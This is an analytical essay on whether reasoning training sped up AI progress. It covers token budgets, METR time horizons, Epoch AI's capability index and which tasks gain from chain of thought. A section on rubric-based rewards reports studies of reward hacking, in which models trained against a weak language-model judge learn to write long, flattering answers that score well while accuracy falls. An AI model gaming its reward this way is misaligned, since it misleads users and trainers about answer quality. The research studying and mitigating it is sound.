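Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This can't be quite right, because Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to November 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model must have had some further training on text, and perhaps other improvements that Anthropic has not disclosed.

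Ord argues that such improvements would only strengthen his conclusion, because the gap at equal length would include them and so overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. He is right about the gap, but a better pre-trained model might also make better use of long reasoning. Some of the 28 points that he attributes to longer output on MATH could then depend on better pre-training too. The sample is also narrow, with only one pair of models and three benchmarks in mathematics and science. Anthropic said when it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet that extended thinking helped most notably in those two fields, so the share from longer output may well be lower elsewhere.

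A more basic difficulty is that the effects of training and length depend on each other. On MATH, the older model scored 57% with short answers. The newer one scored 91% with long answers and, by Ord's estimate, would score 63% with answers as short as the older model's. Nobody has reported what the older model would score if it wrote 30 times as much. If it gained nothing from the extra length, training would be necessary for the entire 34-point improvement. If it gained 28 points, training would account for only 6.

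Ord's 82% is the share of the improvement that would disappear if the newer model had to keep its answers short. The share that would disappear without reasoning training could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because some of the improvement may depend on both training and longer answers.

The true figure is probably towards the upper end, since earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less from reasoning for longer. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of R1 to reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens, one with a total budget of 24,000 tokens and the other with 96,000. Even when allowed up to 128,000 tokens on AIME problems, the first version did worse than the second, which had only 150 steps of training with the longer budget. Extra length therefore helped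 a model more if it had trained with it. Length mattered as well, because a model trained and tested with only 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower than the one with 24,000.

Ord does not dispute this, and describes reinforcement learning as teaching the model to use longer chains of thought productively. In 2026, Epoch AI agreed that the gains from this training come largely with longer chains, but questioned Ord's forecast that further gains will require ever higher running costs.

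Training can also reduce how long a model's answers need to be. In *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), the model starts reinforcement learning with a large token budget so that it can explore long solutions. The budget then shrinks, which forces the model to compress the strategies that worked. To the extent that this succeeds, a gain that first appeared as longer output becomes a gain from training, so any split between the two applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

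### Later generations at equal budgets

The Claude comparison covers only the step from an ordinary model to an early reasoning model. Ord also compared later OpenAI models at equal scores and found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software issues. Better pre-training or data may explain part of these differences, but longer output cannot, because the newer model used fewer tokens for the same result.

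*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader comparison. It covers three generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and three of Anthropic's, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. All six had the same software and token limits on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The study also includes cyber tasks that the institute had run earlier on an overlapping set of models.

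One analysis separated improvement into the number of tasks a model could solve in at least two runs, how reliably it solved those tasks, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five. They used fewer tokens on only four, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. This pattern held among tasks that every model could solve, so the harder tasks that newer models took on do not explain the lack of a reduction.

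Most progress between these generations therefore came from models doing more with the same token budget. But a small budget would have hidden some of the newer models' advantage. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as they used more tokens. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, though the gain varied widely between models and the test had only 12 problems.

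### Longer answers and larger tasks

Spending on inference can also rise because models are doing larger tasks, which would have cost more to give to a person too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Ryan Greenblatt, separates this from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

Suppose a programmer costs $120 an hour and a model can do a one-hour task for $12. If a two-hour task costs $24 with the model, the model is still a tenth of the price of the programmer.

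| Task | Human cost | Model cost | Model cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $120 | $12 | 10% |
| Two hours, same efficiency | $240 | $24 | 10% |
| One hour, five times the compute | $120 | $60 | 50% |

Greenblatt reserves the term inference scaling for cases like the last row. A developer can repeat the step from the first row to the second as long as models keep getting better at long tasks. The last row uses up some of the limited gap between the model's cost and the programmer's, and another doubling of compute would close it. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, his charts use invented data to illustrate what he expects.

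This distinction does not undermine Ord's analysis of the Claude models, because the questions on MATH stayed the same while the model wrote up to 30 times as much, so its cost rose relative to a person's. The distinction matters much more for measures such as METR's time horizon, where the tasks grow. If a short answer costs less than a cent, one that costs 30 times as much is still under 30 cents, the price of about nine seconds of the programmer's time. A company that would otherwise hire an expert can easily afford that increase, even though it can be ruinous for a free chatbot.

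### Cost as a share of human cost

To test Greenblatt's view, one would check whether the cost of running models grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) examines this using a METR chart of the time horizon that each model reached at different levels of spending. METR had told Ord that its total spending was a poor guide, because it keeps running a model until performance stops improving and sometimes goes far past that point. Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours it takes a person, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

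People cost about $120 an hour on this chart. At their lowest, the models' hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3, or 0.3% to 33% of the human rate. The models became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

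GPT-5's figures combine both of Greenblatt's effects. A 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task about $240, or 25 times as much. The longer task accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the remaining factor of 9 comes from spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. By this reading, GPT-5 managed its longest tasks mostly through inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense.

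Ord found a weak tendency for models with longer time horizons to have higher hourly costs, which he calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. But Grok 4 was no more expensive at its best point than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The expensive models all came from OpenAI, and Ord warns that their true costs may be several times lower because METR had only estimated their prices.

METR's David Rein said in an AXRP interview recorded in September 2025 (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that METR limited models to about 8 million tokens per task. On longer tasks, he said, this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a suitable expert, though he did not have exact costs to hand. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, which makes costs harder to estimate from token counts.

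In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) proposes more precise ways to measure this. One is human-relative cost at a fixed score, which is what a person must spend to reach that score divided by what an AI agent must spend. The ratio is the same at every score only if the agent's curve of score against spending matches the human curve with every cost multiplied by the same factor. But GPT-5's ratio falls from about 9 for a 45-minute task to 1 for a two-hour task.

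Another measure is the highest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same amount. METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, applied this measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work and costs very roughly $2,500.

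The agents started from a record set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, their horizons were between $0 and $3,000, so even the best agent matched people only up to a speed-up of about 1.2%, beyond which human work was better value. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR thinks more efficient software would cut costs without changing the horizons much, because the agents' progress levelled off.

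The models themselves made a large difference. When METR retested the final programs, those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting point, and their apparent progress had been random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. On this task, spending more did not make up for the older models' weaknesses.

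## Which kinds of task gain most, and why

The Claude comparison covered only mathematics and science. To see how far the gains extend, Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of these benchmarks. On most of the others, they scored more than 5 percentage points higher. Gains in points can't rank domains precisely, because a benchmark on which ordinary models already score 90% leaves room for a gain of at most 10 points.

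Scores over time show the differences between tasks more clearly. On mock AIME problems, ordinary models improved slowly, while reasoning models scored far above that trend. Reasoning made hardly any difference on GeoBench, in which a model estimates the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's fiction-writing benchmark. On AidanBench, though, which is also open-ended and asks for many creative answers to a question, the reasoning models o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.5, an ordinary model that has a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

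### Where writing out the steps helps

Before o1, chain of thought already helped most on symbolic tasks and mathematics. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, between models that answered directly and models prompted to reason first. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by following exact rules), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

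Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. One dataset was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Up to 95% of the gain from reasoning on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

The researchers also tested whether chain of thought helped more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. For each school mathematics problem, the model first wrote a plan as a Python program. It then gave the answer immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain from chain of thought. Working through the steps helped more, and using the interpreter usually helped more still. Chain of thought therefore helped mainly by letting the model keep track of a calculation, which ordinary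 software can do more reliably.

These were prompted models without o1's kind of training. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on reasoning extends the benefit to more kinds of task. They had a large model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained smaller models to imitate one set of answers or the other. The table shows how many points higher the models trained on reasoning scored than the others.

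| Type of task | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +15.5 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +10.6 | +14.7 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +12.5 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | +3.6 | +8.1 |

At 14 billion parameters, general tasks gained 8 points, far more than in Sprague and colleagues' survey. Mathematics gained about twice as much or more. Part of the gain may come from better examples, since the large model probably answered correctly more often when it reasoned first.

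Boizard and colleagues concluded that the format of the answer matters more than the subject, but they judged performance relative to the compute used. Reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary ones. For the same compute, training a larger model on ordinary answers was usually at least as good. Reasoning matched or beat that approach only on open-ended tasks and in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

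In recent tests, the broad category of a language task was a poor guide to how much reasoning helped. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), turning on reasoning helped models assign fine-grained emotion labels in 12 of 14 comparisons, but results on simpler sentiment tasks were mixed. Results also differ between tests of whether a model can infer what people believe or intend. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models had a clear advantage on ToMBench but did worse than their ordinary counterparts in every pairing on ToMATO.

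Extra test-time compute does not always help, even on tasks with exact rules. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with reasoning switched on. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with or without reasoning on four tasks that it already performed almost perfectly.

### Time horizons in other domains

A benchmark score in mathematics and one in computer use have no common scale. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used human working time as one. METR chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people, and assumed that a model's chance of success falls with task length according to

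p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h))),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how much harder longer tasks are. When t equals h, p is 50%. On METR's own software tasks, β averages about 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

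METR estimated the horizon h and β together when a benchmark reported results by task or by difficulty. If only an overall score was available, it set β to 0.6 and solved for the h that would produce that score. It also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
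| Desktop and browser tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated by a separate method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | – |

METR's method did not work for video because longer videos were not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Many questions about a long video concern only a few moments in it.

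For self-driving, METR used the average distance Teslas travelled between driver takeovers, as recorded by drivers and tracking apps. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. Drivers may use the software mainly where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead. Tesla's system is also not a language model that reasons in text, so its slower progress shows that AI fields advance at different rates, but it doesn't show how much reasoning training would help in driving.

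All the estimates are rough. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated human times for the MATH benchmark by attempting 28 problems himself, of which he got 24 right. He based the times for LiveCodeBench on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. On AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, using only overall scores made progress look faster than using more detailed data. The fiftyfold gap between desktop tasks and mathematics is too large for such errors to explain, but a difference between doubling times of three and five months could easily disappear with better data.

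Computer use has improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of METR's desktop benchmark, OSWorld. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and people scored 72.4%. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

Longer desktop tasks remain much harder. The original benchmark's tasks take an agent fewer than 30 steps on average, while those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take more than 250. Its 108 tasks take humans a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The best model at the benchmark's release in June completed 20.6% of the tasks, and averaged 54.8% with credit for partial completion.

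If every task took 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, a success rate of 20.6% would correspond to a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's 2025 figures imply a horizon of at most about five minutes for computer use, so progress has been rapid, though the tasks differ. But software horizons have grown too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that its software tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is 48 times the 20-minute estimate for desktop work. Desktop work may therefore be as far behind software as it was in 2025.

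### Testing the explanations

Epoch AI's main explanation is that developers can easily check mathematical answers and reward correct ones, whereas fiction is hard to grade. This fits mathematics and fiction but not GeoBench, since a program can easily calculate how far a guess is from the true location. It also can't explain the MMLU results, because a program marks multiple-choice questions about history and algebra in the same way. As the WeirdML results suggested, easy checking is not enough by itself. Developers also have to train for the task, and longer reasoning has to help.

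Developers certainly concentrated on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that people find success in these fields impressive and that programming also has commercial value. Identifying where photographs were taken probably received less attention. Boizard and colleagues' results show how much the choice of training material can matter. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% on open-ended mathematics after training on mathematical reasoning, compared with 74.7% after training on reasoning about general questions. On open-ended general tasks, it scored 69.2% after the mathematical training and 74.2% after the general training. The recent rise in computer-use scores would fit a shift in developers' attention, but the scores don't show how much developers trained for those tasks. The effect of attention is also hard to separate from that of ease of checking, because developers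 prefer tasks that they can check.

Having many problems seems less important by itself. The mathematics set in that experiment had 300,000 examples and the general set had 1.3 million, but the model trained on the smaller set was better at mathematics. Photographs with known locations are also plentiful. Mathematics has many problems already sorted by difficulty, which makes it easier to find ones that a model solves only some of the time. But these comparisons all differ in more than the number of problems, so they cannot measure how much supply contributes.

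Sprague and colleagues' findings support a different explanation, that reasoning helps when a task divides into steps whose results the model can write down and use. The gains were already concentrated in mathematics when models were only prompted to reason, so reinforcement learning on checkable answers cannot be the whole cause. But those models had trained on many written solutions, which may have taught them to reason especially well in mathematics. A task with several steps may still gain little. StrategyQA questions require a model to combine several facts, but each step is simple, and Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helped only a little. There may also be little room for improvement, as with the character tasks that Gemma4 already performed almost perfectly.

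Longer reasoning can't supply a fact a model never learned or a visual detail it can't make out. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), reasoning improves answers to simple factual questions little and sometimes makes them worse. Poor perception could explain the GeoBench results and some of the early failures in computer use. In a sample of 550 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after a sound plan. But perception is only part of the explanation, because models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying text, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another benchmark with images.

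A large gain may require several conditions at once, which would explain these cases. The model must have the relevant information, writing out steps must help it use that information, and developers need a way to reward success and a reason to try. Mathematics meets all of these conditions. Photo location can fail to gain much because the model perceives images poorly, even though answers are easy to check, and fiction because nobody has a reliable way to check it. If this is right, a field that meets all but one condition could improve quickly once developers supply the missing one, as may have happened with short desktop tasks.

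### Rewards without an answer key

Many medical and scientific questions have no single correct answer for a program to look up. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another language model judge which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label them by importance. One version of their reward is

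r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights).

If a rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches a known result, scoring against it gives an ordinary verifiable reward. In another version, which did best overall, a judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment, the model was trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

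| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly gave a more useful reward than the judge's unaided score. But in the main evaluation, GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models' HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. On GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions provide a more independent test, the best rubric method beat training on the unaided score by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

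*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer does no harm in GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. But if the judge gives extra points to long or flattering answers, those answers get an advantage over others in their group, so training makes the model write more of them, even if answer quality stays the same or falls.

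Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this happens. Every 25 training steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. A common mistake by the training judge was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

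A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, reduced the share of rejected criteria to 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The medical model kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training. But accurate judging could not make up for gaps in the rubric. The three frontier models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without it.

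The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including things such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead. The overall preferences came from language models, though, so doctors might judge the trade-off differently.

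In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same split between judges on new medical questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also grade the answers every 20 steps. The training judge's score rose to 72%, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A consistently stricter standard would explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

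Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the model cannot rely on satisfying the same ones every time. In science, ignoring about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Even then, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts, and developers could combine the two approaches.

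These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier developers can use better judges. Still, the results suggest why progress may be slower where answers are hard to check. R1-Zero kept improving at mathematics for more than 10,000 steps when its answers were checked exactly, while some of the models in these experiments got worse after a few hundred steps with a weak judge. More compute does not help once a model has learned to exploit the judge, so developers would first have to improve the judge or the rubric.

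### The tasks that benchmarks leave out

Epoch AI's finding that 90% of benchmarks improved may not hold for useful tasks, because benchmarks can include a larger share of tasks that are easy to score. Suppose reasoning adds 20 points on easily scored tasks and 2 points on all others. The average gain would be about 18 points on a set of benchmarks where 90% are easy to score, but only about 7 points on the work people care about if 30% of it is easy to score.

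The shares in this example are invented, but there is evidence of such a bias. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) examined which benchmarks the developers of prominent model families used. After 2023, these developers adopted many new benchmarks in mathematics and programming but none in reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning, although researchers had published several. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a collection of comparisons between o1 and earlier models, warns that researchers test models on tasks where they expect gains and may be less likely to report disappointing results.

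METR's comparison across domains has the same weakness. Apart from self-driving, it uses only benchmarks, which are nearly always cheap to run and score, and therefore easy to train on. METR also suspects that people create benchmarks in fields that are about to progress. Management and nursing, which it describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the benchmarks covers.

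Even within software, automatic scoring can make gains look broader than they are, since a program can pass every test and still need a good deal of work before anyone can use it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

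## Whether AI progress as a whole sped up when reasoning models arrived

To test whether AI progress sped up, researchers need a scale that covers models from before and after o1. No single benchmark can compare models over a long period, because a test that was hard for GPT-4 in 2023 is usually too easy for a model from 2026, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of today's hard tests. The ECI covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon does so by ranking tasks by how long they take people.

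### Two scales for general ability

The ECI treats a benchmark score as the product of two unknowns, the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built on the same principle. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the ECI, whole benchmarks take the place of questions.

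Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.2. A model with an ability of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50% and one at 150 would score 88%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both sets. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. Many scores are uncertain by several points. For example, in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130.

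For most of its tasks, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or security to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR estimates the horizon from the results with the same kind of curve it used to compare domains.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would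 probably need less time.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

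The doubling time is shorter the later the series starts, as one would expect if growth had sped up. However, the new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the exact speed of the trend depends on the choice of tasks. A post about the update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

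The long tasks are the weakest part of the scale. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The correction hardly affects the trend, because it is only a quarter of a doubling in a series that has doubled more than seven times since early 2024. METR's 16-hour limit on reliable measurements matters more, because models reached it in the spring of 2026 and the series can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down since.

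### Eight curves and results held back

Epoch AI's April 2026 test used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, which represents constant progress. The second was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The third was a line that could bend once, at a point chosen by a program. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

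A more flexible curve nearly always fits past results better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

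The pair of lines did best across the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. METR's horizons were on a logarithmic scale, so a steeper line there means the horizon took less time to double. On any one measure, though, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The data therefore support a speed-up but don't show whether it was sudden or gradual.

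Epoch AI also chose its candidate curves in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had done well. Testing on later results protects against curves that are too flexible, but not against choosing the dividing line with hindsight. Separating reasoning models from other models is also nearly the same as separating them by date, because almost every leading model since early 2025 has been a reasoning model. Any other change that laboratories made around the end of 2024 would produce much the same pair of lines.

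A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. This is only weak evidence against a general speed-up, because the test has unusual limits and a short record from before reasoning models. The other three measures are not strong evidence for a speed-up either, because they emphasize mathematics and programming.

### Fourteen points a year against six

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When o1-preview was released, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

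The figure of 6 depends heavily on where the series starts. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record had reached only 126.5 when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The record then rose by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. A straight line through the nine records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by about 11 points a year. Most of the gap between 6 and 14 therefore reflects the difference between 2023 and 2024 rather than between ordinary models and reasoning models.

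Any trend line that starts from GPT-4 would be too flat if GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time. An older Epoch AI table lists GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022. From there to Claude 3 Opus, the record rose by about 4 points a year, even including the jump to GPT-4. GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, but this suggests that progress did speed up in 2024, including among ordinary models.

The ordinary series also ends early because Epoch AI, for simplicity, treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Leaving out GPT-4.1 makes no difference, since it scored slightly below GPT-4.5. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 reached 140.6 in July 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached 143.8 that September. Epoch AI's older table lists both as "Instruct" versions, which usually means a model answers without a long chain of thought.

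Adding these two models raises the slope of the full series of ordinary models from 6.4 to about 7.8 points a year. The slope since Claude 3 Opus stays at about 11, so ordinary models seem to have kept improving at the faster pace for at least another seven months. Qwen3-Max's score is especially uncertain, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Both models may have been trained on text written by reasoning models.

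The same table allows a more direct comparison between related models with and without long reasoning.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | ECI scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 133.1 and 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 | 135.2 and 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 134.3 and 141.8 | 7.5 |
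| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 139.0 and 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 140.6 and 146.1 | 5.5 |

Except for Google's pair, the reasoning model is 5 to 8 points ahead. If reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and ordinary ones by 6, this lead should have grown by about 4 points in the first half of 2025, but in these pairs it didn't grow. That fits a one-off jump followed by similar rates of progress better than a lead that keeps growing. But five pairs from different companies aren't enough to settle this, and the lead would also stay constant if ordinary models were improving by learning from reasoning models.

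### An acceleration that began before o1

Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI to April 2024 by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at the bend. The 90% interval for the date ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the original cause.

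This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method required the two parts of the line to meet. If ability jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster than before, a line that cannot jump would have to steepen before then to reach the later scores. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models show how large this effect could be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The interval for the date comes from the same method, so it can't rule out a jump in September.

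The scores of individual models are better evidence that the acceleration started early. Between February and late September 2024, the best ECI score of an ordinary model rose by 6.2 points, a rate of about 11 points a year. The last model in that period was a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released 12 days after o1-preview. Google could hardly have trained it on o1's answers in that time.

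METR's original estimates follow a similar pattern. Claude 3 Opus and the versions of GPT-4 up to April 2024 had horizons of 5 to 9 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024. o1-preview then reached 22 minutes, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30. These estimates have wide intervals, but the rise began before o1-preview. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration in METR's data, about 40%, than in the ECI.

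DeepSeek's models also suggest that the first reasoning models gained less on long software tasks than on the mix of benchmarks in the ECI. R1's horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 18 for DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same pre-trained model. The difference is just over half a doubling, or three to four months of progress at METR's long-run rate. On the ECI, R1 led V3 by 6.6 points, or about a year of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year.

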